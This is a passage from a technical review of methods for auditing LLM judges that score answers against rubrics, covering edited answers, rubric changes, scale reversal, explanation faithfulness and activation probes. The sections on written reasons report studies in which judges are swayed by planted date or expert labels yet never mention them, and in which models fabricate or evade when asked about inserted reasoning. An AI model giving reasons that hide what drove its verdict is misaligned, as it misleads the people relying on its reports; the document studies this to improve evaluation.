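Bhat and Varma tested for this possibility in the study whose $R^2$ values ranged from 0.755 to 0.934. They ran four models with three prompts on four datasets and ranked the traits by how much each seemed to count in the judges' overall scores. They then compared this ranking with the one for people. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was between −0.07 and 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With five traits, a $\tau$ of 0.20 would mean that judges and people agree on the order of six of the ten pairs. Strong correlations between traits can make such a ranking unreliable, so the low $\tau$ values don't prove that judges and people have different priorities. Their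 test with degraded texts provides stronger evidence, because a good fit did not guarantee sensitivity to the damage.

These $R^2$ values are all higher than those of Feuer and colleagues, whose best judge reached 0.738. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Arena-Hard Auto's questions vary, so the judges could weigh the items differently each time. A single set of weights should fit better when every text is a summary or an essay scored on the same traits.

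Bhat and Varma's own analysis also points to the task. The structure the rubric imposed accounted for 38.4% of the variance in how the judges' scores fitted together, 17 times as much as the choice of model (2.2%). But that comparison covers only four models. Feuer and colleagues kept the benchmark and items fixed, and their judges still ranged from about 0.1 to 0.74, so the choice of judge can matter a great deal.

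### Degrading one quality of an answer

The more direct experiment makes an answer worse in one respect and has the judge grade both versions:

1. Choose about 100 answers to varied questions, all of which do well on the item.
2. Write a version of each that is worse on that quality alone. For the dose item, this could mean changing one number.
3. Write another version with an irrelevant edit of about the same size, as a placebo.
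4. Have people score all the versions on every item, without telling them which edit is which. Drop any answer where the target quality didn't fall or another quality changed.
5. Have the judge grade each version in a fresh call, and grade the original twice.
6. Average the changes in every item score and in the overall score.

If $x_n$ is an original answer and $x_n^{(j)}$ the version with quality $j$ degraded, the effect on score $k$ is

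$$\Delta_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[s_k\big(x_n^{(j)}\big) - s_k(x_n)\Big]$$

where $k$ can be any item or the overall score. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) uses averages of this kind, with 12 types of edit to titles and summaries, to compare judges' sensitivity across languages.

The table shows an invented result for 100 fever replies. The judge scores three items from 0 to 10 and gives an overall score from 0 to 100. An earlier regression fitted a weight of 4 for the dose and 3 for each of the other two items, so a one-point drop on plain language should go with a 3-point drop overall.

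| Version | Dose | Warning signs | Plain language | Overall | Overall change predicted by the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, graded again | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Two paragraphs swapped (placebo) | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Wrong dose | −6.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −25.0 | −25.8 |
| Warning signs removed | −0.3 | −7.0 | 0.0 | −21.0 | −22.2 |
| Difficult language | −0.2 | −0.1 | −5.0 | −0.5 | −16.1 |

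The plain-language item has the same fitted weight as the warning-signs item but no detectable influence on the overall score. Difficult language in the answer lowered the judge's score on that item by 5 points, but the overall score hardly changed. The fitted weight could have come from good organisation, which isn't in the rubric but may often accompany plain language.

The item scores help explain why the overall score did or didn't change. If neither the overall score nor the plain language score had changed, the judge might have missed the edit, or the edit might have been too mild. If every item score had fallen by 3 points, the edit would have hurt the judge's general impression, and the drop in the overall score would be weak evidence of the plain language item's influence. This would be another case of the halo effect, which *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) also reports in LLM judges.

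### Noise, placebos and failed edits

The repeat run shows how much scores move when nothing has changed. If repeated scores for an answer have a standard deviation of 6 points out of 100, about what Yagubyan found, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 8.5. The average difference over 100 answers then has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. The difficult language could therefore have a real effect of a point or two, and a finding of "no influence" should always come with such an interval. To save money, an analyst with a large set of answers can repeat only a random sample, as Rao and Callison-Burch did with 10% of their whole-rubric requests.

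The placebo shows whether the judge reacts to any edit at all. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gives a formal condition for a failure. If $p$ is the quality to judge, and $y_f$ is an answer $y$ with an added feature that doesn't affect $p$, then the evaluation $R$ should stay the same. The judge is "distracted" if

$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p)$$

An answer's length often affects a judge's score. In *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark of the logic in research reports, making a report longer without changing its logic was the most reliable way to mislead the judges. If the degraded version of an answer is also shorter than the original, its score might drop only because of its length. The placebo should then shorten the answer by the same amount.

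*ReportLogic* also damaged one of eight logical qualities of a report in each of 300 sampled cases and counted how often a judge preferred the damaged report. OpenAI's o3 preferred it unusually often when the defect was a missing link between evidence and claim, or a gap between neighbouring sentences. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may fill such gaps themselves. A judge of fever replies could similarly infer a warning sign that the text only hints at, so the edit has to remove the hints too.

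An analyst should write down what each edit is supposed to do before running the judge. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for inspecting LLM judges, requires a specification for each type of edit that covers when it applies, what should happen to the verdict, and how to check the edited text. It also helps to include easy answers with known scores, because if a judge misgrades those, its score changes after small edits mean little. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) added an empty answer sheet and a reference sheet to its test. The empty sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the reference sheet averaged 99% of full marks.

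### Edits whose effect people decided

The hardest step is establishing that an edit changed what it was meant to and nothing else. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people decide this. They tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One model family wrote the edits, a second checked them, and a third did the judging, so that a blind spot in one family would not decide the result.

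The study measured two properties of a judge $J$:

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \text{ for edits that preserve the correct verdict}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \text{ for edits that change it}$$

Here $Tx$ is the edited version of text $x$. A judge that always returns the same verdict has a perfect $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0. A judge that reverses its verdict after every edit has an $S$ of 0 and a perfect $R$ of 1. Neither judge uses the claim, so a study that reports only one of the two numbers can make a useless judge look perfect.

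Three annotators compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were supposed to make a claim stronger or broader. Of the 190 placebo edits, only 96 remained in the analysis. The main problem was padding with phrases such as "as is well known", which looked like filler but claimed something that the evidence didn't support. In the first batch, the annotators judged that padding had changed the claim in 67.4% of 46 sentences. Instructions to the model that wrote the edits didn't solve this. A program that checked for a fixed list of phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed too often about added text, so the researchers excluded both types of edit that lengthened a sentence.

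Seven judges then gave graded scores, which Chen and colleagues converted into verdicts with cut-offs that kept every judge's $S$ at 0.90 or higher. The averages were 0.945 for $S$ and only 0.319 for $R$. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest $R$, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093. The results by type of edit were:

| Edit | What it should do | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Broaden the claim | 44.5% |
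| Extension to a neighbouring field | Broaden the claim | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general property | Broaden the claim | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Broaden the claim | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Make the claim firmer | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Make the claim firmer | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Make the claim firmer | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Nothing | 8.4% |
| Register changed | Nothing | 5.3% |
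| Format changed | Nothing | 2.9% |

On average, judges reacted to 38.3% of the edits that broadened a claim and 26.2% of those that made it firmer. All seven judges reacted more often to broadening, although removing a condition had more effect than two of the broadening edits. A judge scoring whether a reply "avoids overclaiming" might therefore react to "all children" more often than to a missing "may".

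An $R$ of 0.319 can understate how often judges responded to the edits, because a score can fall without crossing the cut-off. Some of the other 68% of edits may also have been too subtle to justify a different verdict. An analyst with graded item scores can capture the smaller drops by averaging the changes in score, as in the fever table.

High agreement with human labels would not have revealed this weakness. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features alone, such as length and punctuation, and these matched 67.4% of the human preferences in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. A judge could score well on such a set while missing many of the changes that matter.

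### Deleting, reweighting or rewording an item

The second experiment keeps the answers fixed and changes one rubric item. If the overall score is a sum of recorded verdicts, deleting or reweighting an item only requires recalculating it. If the judge returns its own overall score, it has to grade the same answers again with each version of the rubric.

Deleting an item tests the influence of its text, which may differ from the influence of the quality it describes. Many judges would penalise a fever reply without warning signs even if the rubric never mentioned them. To separate the two, the analyst can combine the experiments and grade both intact and degraded answers with both rubrics. Here are some invented average scores:

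| Rubric | Original replies | Warning signs removed | Cost of the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the warning signs item | 74 | 53 | 21 |
| Without it | 75 | 57 | 18 |

Removing the warning signs from a reply lowers its score by 21 points, but only 3 of those points are due to the item's text. An analyst who only deleted the item and regraded the original replies would have seen a change of 1 point, and might have concluded that warning signs hardly matter to this judge.

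The same design can test whether the judge applies an item's weight. If the rubric raises the dose from 20% to 40% of the score, a wrong dose should lower the score by twice as many points. If the drop stays the same, the judge isn't applying the weight given in the prompt.

The controls need some adapting. The noise baseline is a repeat run with the unchanged rubric. For a placebo, the analyst can paraphrase the item. Deleting an item also shortens the prompt, so it helps to compare the result with deleting an item that can't apply to any of the answers, such as one about injections in the fever rubric. To check that a change affected only its target, the analyst needs the judge's verdicts on the other items, which should stay the same. People should also apply the old and new wordings to a few answers, because a supposed paraphrase can change what the item requires.

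When Asgari and colleagues cut their hand-written security rubrics from six items to four and then to two, the share of flawed reports that the judge caught fell from 100% to 74.0% and then to 52.1%. The share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. They removed the items in pairs and in a fixed order, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one item.

Rewording an item can weaken it as much as deleting it. Sonnet and Haiku revised the same rubric as Opus, which had deleted the open-ended item about every other real weakness. Sonnet turned that item into a closed list of the weaknesses it expected, and the share of unexpected omissions that the judge caught fell from 100% to 25.0%. Haiku kept the question but in several cases added what the answer should be, and the share was 66.7%. The models revised other items too, but with the revised rubrics the judge still caught all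 60 reports with other planted flaws.

A more drastic test reverses an item's meaning and keeps the answer fixed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* did this for 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama, even less often than when the study reversed the answers instead. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and some verdicts may have stayed the same because the reversed items weren't exact opposites of the originals. For example, a reply that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives a wrong dose".

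In the same study, classifiers trained on the item's text, without the answer, predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. This could be because some items are harder to satisfy than others, so the reversal test is more informative.

A rewording that looks like an improvement needs the same checks. In *ResearchRubrics*, having a language model expand and rephrase the items reduced agreement between the judge and people by 15% to 20%, although adding short examples to the original items increased it. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting contested clauses to make them clearer increased the judges' agreement with each other, but not with people.

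### Turning the scale upside down

Some changes to a rubric should not affect any answer's grade. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested one by reversing the numbers on a scale while keeping the descriptions in place, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They then converted each score $s$ back to the original scale, using $6 - s$ for a five-point scale. If the judge follows the descriptions, the converted score should match the score it gave before the reversal.

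Each judge graded every answer twice with the normal scale and once with the reversed one. The effect of the reversal is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of scores that match between the two normal runs and $A_{\text{flip}}$ the share that match between the first normal run and the reversed run.

The audit covered seven judges on five benchmarks, which makes 35 combinations. The reversal reduced agreement in 34 of them and made no difference in the other. In 30, the reduction was larger than 2 percentage points. Even with the randomness setting at its minimum, the two normal runs matched on only 64.3% to 97.7% of scores, so the noise baseline was essential. Two judges of news summaries show why:

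| Judge | Two normal runs matched | Normal and reversed runs matched | Effect of the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |

Without the first column, the two judges look equally robust. In fact, most of GPT-5.4's disagreement was ordinary variation between runs, while most of Gemma's came from the reversal. (GPT-5.4's effect is 4.2 instead of 4.3 because of rounding.)

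The analyst should also repeat the edited condition, because it may be noisier than the original. In a supplementary test of GPT-4o-mini, two normal runs matched on 90.2% of scores and two reversed runs matched on 86.6%. Using the average of these two rates as the baseline lowered the effect from 25.2 to 23.4 points, which is still large.

For six of the seven judges, the effect on the summaries was smallest for consistency with the source text and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges apply a criterion more reliably when they can check it against something outside the answer. They offer this only as a hypothesis, partly because safety was also strongly affected despite its fairly explicit criteria. The reversed scale may itself also be confusing, since few rubrics give the best answer a 1. The audit used whole-number ratings, so its figures don't apply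 to yes/no items.

Averaging the normal and reversed scores raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. Averaging any two runs reduces noise, so the fairest baseline is the average of two runs with the normal scale.

### Items that overlap or depend on each other

Deleting items one at a time understates their influence when two of them cover the same thing. Suppose the fever rubric includes both "lists the warning signs" and "explains when to seek urgent help", and a set of replies that do neither averages 50 points. Deleting either item leaves the average at 50, because the judge still marks the replies down for the omission under the other item. Deleting both raises the average by 12 points, to 62.

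The experiment can't divide those 12 points between the items. The Shapley value would assign 6 to each, but this split is a convention and doesn't show that either item caused 6 points by itself.

This problem can occur even when items don't overlap. *Not All Criteria Matter* describes a wrong answer about the capital of France that beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. If a rubric has three equally weighted items, for correctness, the heading and the closing, the wrong answer wins 2 to 1. Deleting either style item produces a tie, and the correct answer wins only if both are deleted.

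Changes to the answer can interact too, as with the invented judge that rewarded plain language mostly in replies with the warning signs. In the replies it scored highest, removing the warning signs lowered the score by 68 points and using difficult language lowered it by 30, but doing both lowered it by only 70. A quality's influence therefore depends on which replies the analyst starts with.

Testing every combination of five items takes 32 versions of the rubric. Testing only the full rubric and the versions made by removing one or two items takes 16, which is enough to find overlapping pairs but not effects that involve three or more items. With longer rubrics, the analyst can limit the pairs to items that people consider similar or that nearly always receive the same verdict.

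Some items can't be separated completely. A reply that gives the wrong dose fails both the item on dosing and "contains no medical errors". The analyst can test the general item without changing the dose by introducing a different medical error. But the dosing item can't be tested separately in the same way, so the analyst should report the effect of a wrong dose as the joint effect of the two items.

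## What written reasons and internal activations can show

Experiments with edited answers require many new gradings. Even when a judge gives no item scores, other evidence of what produced its overall score may take less work to obtain. Many judges write a few sentences of explanation beside the score. An analyst who runs the model on their own computers can also record its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes a text.

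### Reasons before the score and reasons after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on what came before it. If a judge grading a reply about fever writes "the dose is missing" and then a rating of 5, the sentence may have influenced the rating. It can't have done so if the rating came first, although the judge may still have reacted to the missing dose. An explanation requested in a later message is weaker evidence, because the judge then has its own rating in context and can produce reasons to fit it.

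Reasoning that a judge writes before its score can also leave out what influenced the score. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which models followed a hint in the prompt but rarely mentioned it in their step-by-step reasoning.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers insert a sentence into a model's private reasoning that gives it grounds to leave an item out of a list. They then ask the model why the item is missing and classify its explanation as disclosing the inserted sentence, fabricating another reason or evading the question. An analyst could similarly insert "the missing source is a serious fault" into a judge's reasoning. A lower rating would show that the judge uses its reasoning. If the judge's later explanation of that rating didn't mention the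 missing source, this would show that explanations given on request can be unreliable.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make judges stick to their reasons. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases of each other, so a tie was usually the right verdict. Labels claimed that one summary came from a language model and the other from older software. The judges worked in three formats:

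- a verdict with a brief reason
- the same, with an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency
- notes with quotations on each of these criteria, which the judge couldn't change afterwards, followed by scores based only on the notes

When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts in the first format and 76% to 82% in the second, but only 5% to 22% in the third. Naming the criteria made judges more biased toward padded summaries. Adding redundant text to a summary raised its share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points in the first format, 9 to 14 in the second and at most 2 in the third.

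Fixed notes therefore look promising, but the study reports no confidence intervals. Judges with fixed notes also rated 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs as ties, which left few preferences that could change. The prompt for the second format requires the verdict before the explanation, which may be why the criteria helped so little.

### Testing whether a stated reason mattered

If a judge says that it marked a reply down for a missing dose, the analyst can add the dose and have the judge grade the reply again, with the controls used for any edited answer. The same test is useful for replies whose explanations don't mention the dose. Suppose that 100 replies lack the dose and the judge complains about it in 60 of them. If adding it raises the score by about 20 points in both groups, the dose affects this judge's scores, but the explanations don't show which replies lost points for it. If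 the rise is 20 points in the first group and 2 in the second, the explanations help identify those replies.

A stated reason can be true even when fixing the problem it names wouldn't change the result. For example, under the all-must-pass rule, adding a missing dose won't make a reply pass if it also fails another item. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies this problem in explanations of denied requests. It checks whether changing exactly the facts an explanation names would get the request allowed.

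The study also asked three LLM judges to rate explanations of denials that had several reasons. The table shows how well two of their ratings separated explanations that would work from those that wouldn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Judge | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would acting on them work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

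Asking about the outcome worked much better for two of the judges. But the analyst can't know in advance whether a judge is more like GPT-6 Luna or Qwen, and so still has to run the actual test for some explanations.

### Planted cues that judges don't mention

Changing a cited feature can't reveal an influence that the judge never cites, but the analyst can test for one by planting a cue and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a sentence about each text, such as one saying it was written in 1950 or in 2025, and then swapped the two sentences in each pair.

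GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled as recent and 42% when it was labelled as old, so changing the dates must have changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source changed the rate by 18 points. Whatever the labels were, none of the explanations from either judge mentioned them. The explanations cited strengths such as clarity and completeness.

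A judge may be justified in preferring recent answers to factual questions, but its explanation should then mention the date. The prompt also required the judge to give its choice before its reason, so the study tests only explanations written after the verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are the results for four of the judges with the date labels:

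| Judge | Shift, questions | Reasons that mention the date, questions | Shift, stories | Reasons that mention the date, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

On factual questions, Qwen mentioned the date in most of its reasons but still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning the influence didn't remove it. On stories, it shifted almost as much but rarely mentioned the date. An analyst who trusted its reasons on stories because they had seemed reliable on factual questions would have been misled.

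Some biases do appear in judges' written reasons. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a judge gave citations as a reason for favouring an answer, even when they were fake. The judges in these cue studies are all older models, and newer ones may state their biases more often. An analyst can check this by running the same test on the judge in question.

### Naming a fact without revealing its weight

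An accurate explanation may not show how much a fault lowered the score. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. Each grader had the question, a reference answer and the official rubric.

One answer about company law reached the right conclusions but didn't cite Section 1023/1, a good-faith exception that the reference answer treats as decisive. The rubric gives a correct answer 0 to 1 points if its reasoning is "unusable", 5 to 6 if it is "acceptable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good", but doesn't specify which label applies to an answer with this omission.

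| Grader | Score out of 10 | Category of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | Unusable |
| Examiner B | 7 | Good |
| Examiner C | 8 | Good |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | Acceptable |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | Acceptable |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | Acceptable |

All six graders recognised that the answer didn't cite Section 1023/1. The three models in the table named the section in their explanations, both for this answer and for two others that omitted it. But a student who read only "does not cite Section 1023/1" couldn't tell whether the omission had lowered the score by two points or nine.

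Two smaller models differed even more on another of these answers, with GPT-5.4 Nano giving 1 point and GPT-5.4 Mini giving 8. In its explanations, Nano treated a missing citation as a major error, while Mini noted that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete but gave high marks because the conclusion was correct.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal analyses but gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 points. Someone reading its explanations one at a time would not have noticed that it used only two scores.

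The sample is too small to estimate how often judges disagree like this, but one case shows that an explanation can identify a fault without showing how much it affected the score. To measure that effect, an analyst could add the missing citation to the answer and see how much each judge's score rises.

### Extracting general rules from many decisions

Instead of reading explanations one at a time, an analyst can look for rules that reproduce many of a judge's decisions. Such rules are a surrogate for the judge, like fitted weights but in words. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extracted rules from two models that classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The method has four steps:

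1. A language model suggests concepts that support each possible decision on a prompt.
2. A separate program estimates which words in the prompt influenced the judge.
3. Another language model keeps only the concepts that those words support.
4. The method merges similar concepts from many prompts into general rules.

One judge wrongly classified a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. The explanation was that "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery" made the prompt harmful despite the "culinary context". For a judge that scores replies about fever, a rule might give a low score to a reply that omits the warning signs, even if the dose is correct.

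Across seven datasets, the rules matched 71% to 98% of the decisions of one judge, Granite Guardian, and 57% to 97% of those of the other, LlamaGuard. Some of the high figures are easy to reach. For example, SimpleSafetyTests consists of harmful prompts, so always predicting "harmful" would also do well. On XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look dangerous, the rules matched 74% of Granite Guardian's decisions and 60% of LlamaGuard's. The figures don't separate the prompts used to build the rules from new ones, so agreement on new prompts could be lower.

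The rules were hard for people to use. Two groups, with about nine people in each, predicted a judge's decisions on ten XSTest prompts after reading a set of rules. The group given the new rules was right 60% of the time, and the group given rules from an older, word-based method was right 58% of the time. The difference was not significant.

As with fitted weights, good predictions wouldn't prove that a judge follows the extracted rules. The classifiers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* predicted verdicts better than chance without seeing the answers. An analyst should test the rules on answers to new questions, compare their accuracy with that of always predicting the most common decision, and then edit answers to see whether the concepts named in the rules affect the judge's decisions.

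### Reading item verdicts from activations

A judge's activations may contain information that its output leaves out. The simplest tool for finding it is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the activations $h$ at one point in the model and estimates the probability that the answer satisfies an item:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The analyst leaves the model unchanged and learns only $w$ and $b$, from answers with known verdicts on that item or on many items.

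In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 models to reproduce GPT-4o's item verdicts. The model read a question, an answer and one rubric item, and the probe used the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. On science questions, the probe for the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a macro-F1 of 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.443 for the model's written verdicts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.864 and 0.609.

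Part of this gap arises because the models have difficulty expressing a verdict. Unreadable verdicts counted as invalid. Training the smaller model to write verdicts raised its score on the science questions to 0.708. On PointRubric, the same training raised the accuracy of its written verdicts from 0.518 to 0.902, slightly above the probe's 0.875.

The probes don't decompose an overall score, because each prompt contains a single item and the probes predict GPT-4o's verdict, not the small model's own. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly uses small models' activations to predict a larger model's evaluation scores. Both results suggest that small models' activations contain more information about quality than their outputs do, but not that this information affects the models' own ratings.

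Probes need a label for whatever the analyst wants to find. A sparse autoencoder, which Movva and colleagues applied to embeddings of answers, doesn't. It can also learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few "features" out of a very long list, and ideally each feature responds to one recognisable thing. Three studies give examples:

- *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model, so that an analyst can trace each reward to a few features.
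- *SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features in a reward model and uses them to choose which training data to corrupt or clean.
- *SparseRM* (2025) lists features of a language model that help distinguish true answers from false ones. One responds to "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another to joking and pranks.

These features are not rubric items. The feature for untrue remarks might respond to a wrong dose, a wrong temperature or a false claim about aspirin, and there may be no feature for the item "lists the warning signs that call for emergency care".

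### Why readable information may have no effect

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the judge may not use it for the score. Suppose that the score depends on the activations through a simple weighted sum, $s = u \cdot h + c$, and that $v$ is the probe's direction $w$, scaled to length 1. Removing whatever the activations contain along that direction gives

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v, \qquad s' - s = -(v \cdot h)(u \cdot v)$$

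If $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, $u \cdot v$ is zero and the score stays the same, even if the probe identifies every correct dose. The model may carry the information for another purpose, such as writing an explanation. In a real judge, later layers transform the activations, so the analyst has to make the change and let the model finish its rating to see whether the score changes.

None of these studies recovers rubric-item contributions from a judge that was producing an overall score, and a limited search found no other study that does. Nor did it find one that changes a rubric judge's activations to measure an item's influence. *SAFER* comes closest, but it changes the training data. An experiment on the fever judge could work like this:

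1. Give the judge the whole rubric and record its activations just before it writes the overall score.
2. Train a probe for the dose item on answers that people have labelled.
3. Test the probe on new answers, including good replies with a wrong dose and poor replies with a correct one. Otherwise, it may have learned to detect general quality.
4. Remove the probe's direction from the activations and let the judge write its score.
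5. Remove random directions of the same size as a control, and check whether probes for the other items still work.

If the score changed much more than in the control and the other probes still worked, the judge would probably be using its internal information about the dose. An unchanged score would be harder to interpret, because the judge might encode the same information in another direction or at another token.

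The experiment requires labels for every item of interest and access to the model's activations, which commercial providers don't normally offer. An analyst who has both could learn more about how the judge reaches its score. But someone who only needs to know how much a wrong dose lowers the score can edit the answers and regrade them, which also works with a commercial judge.
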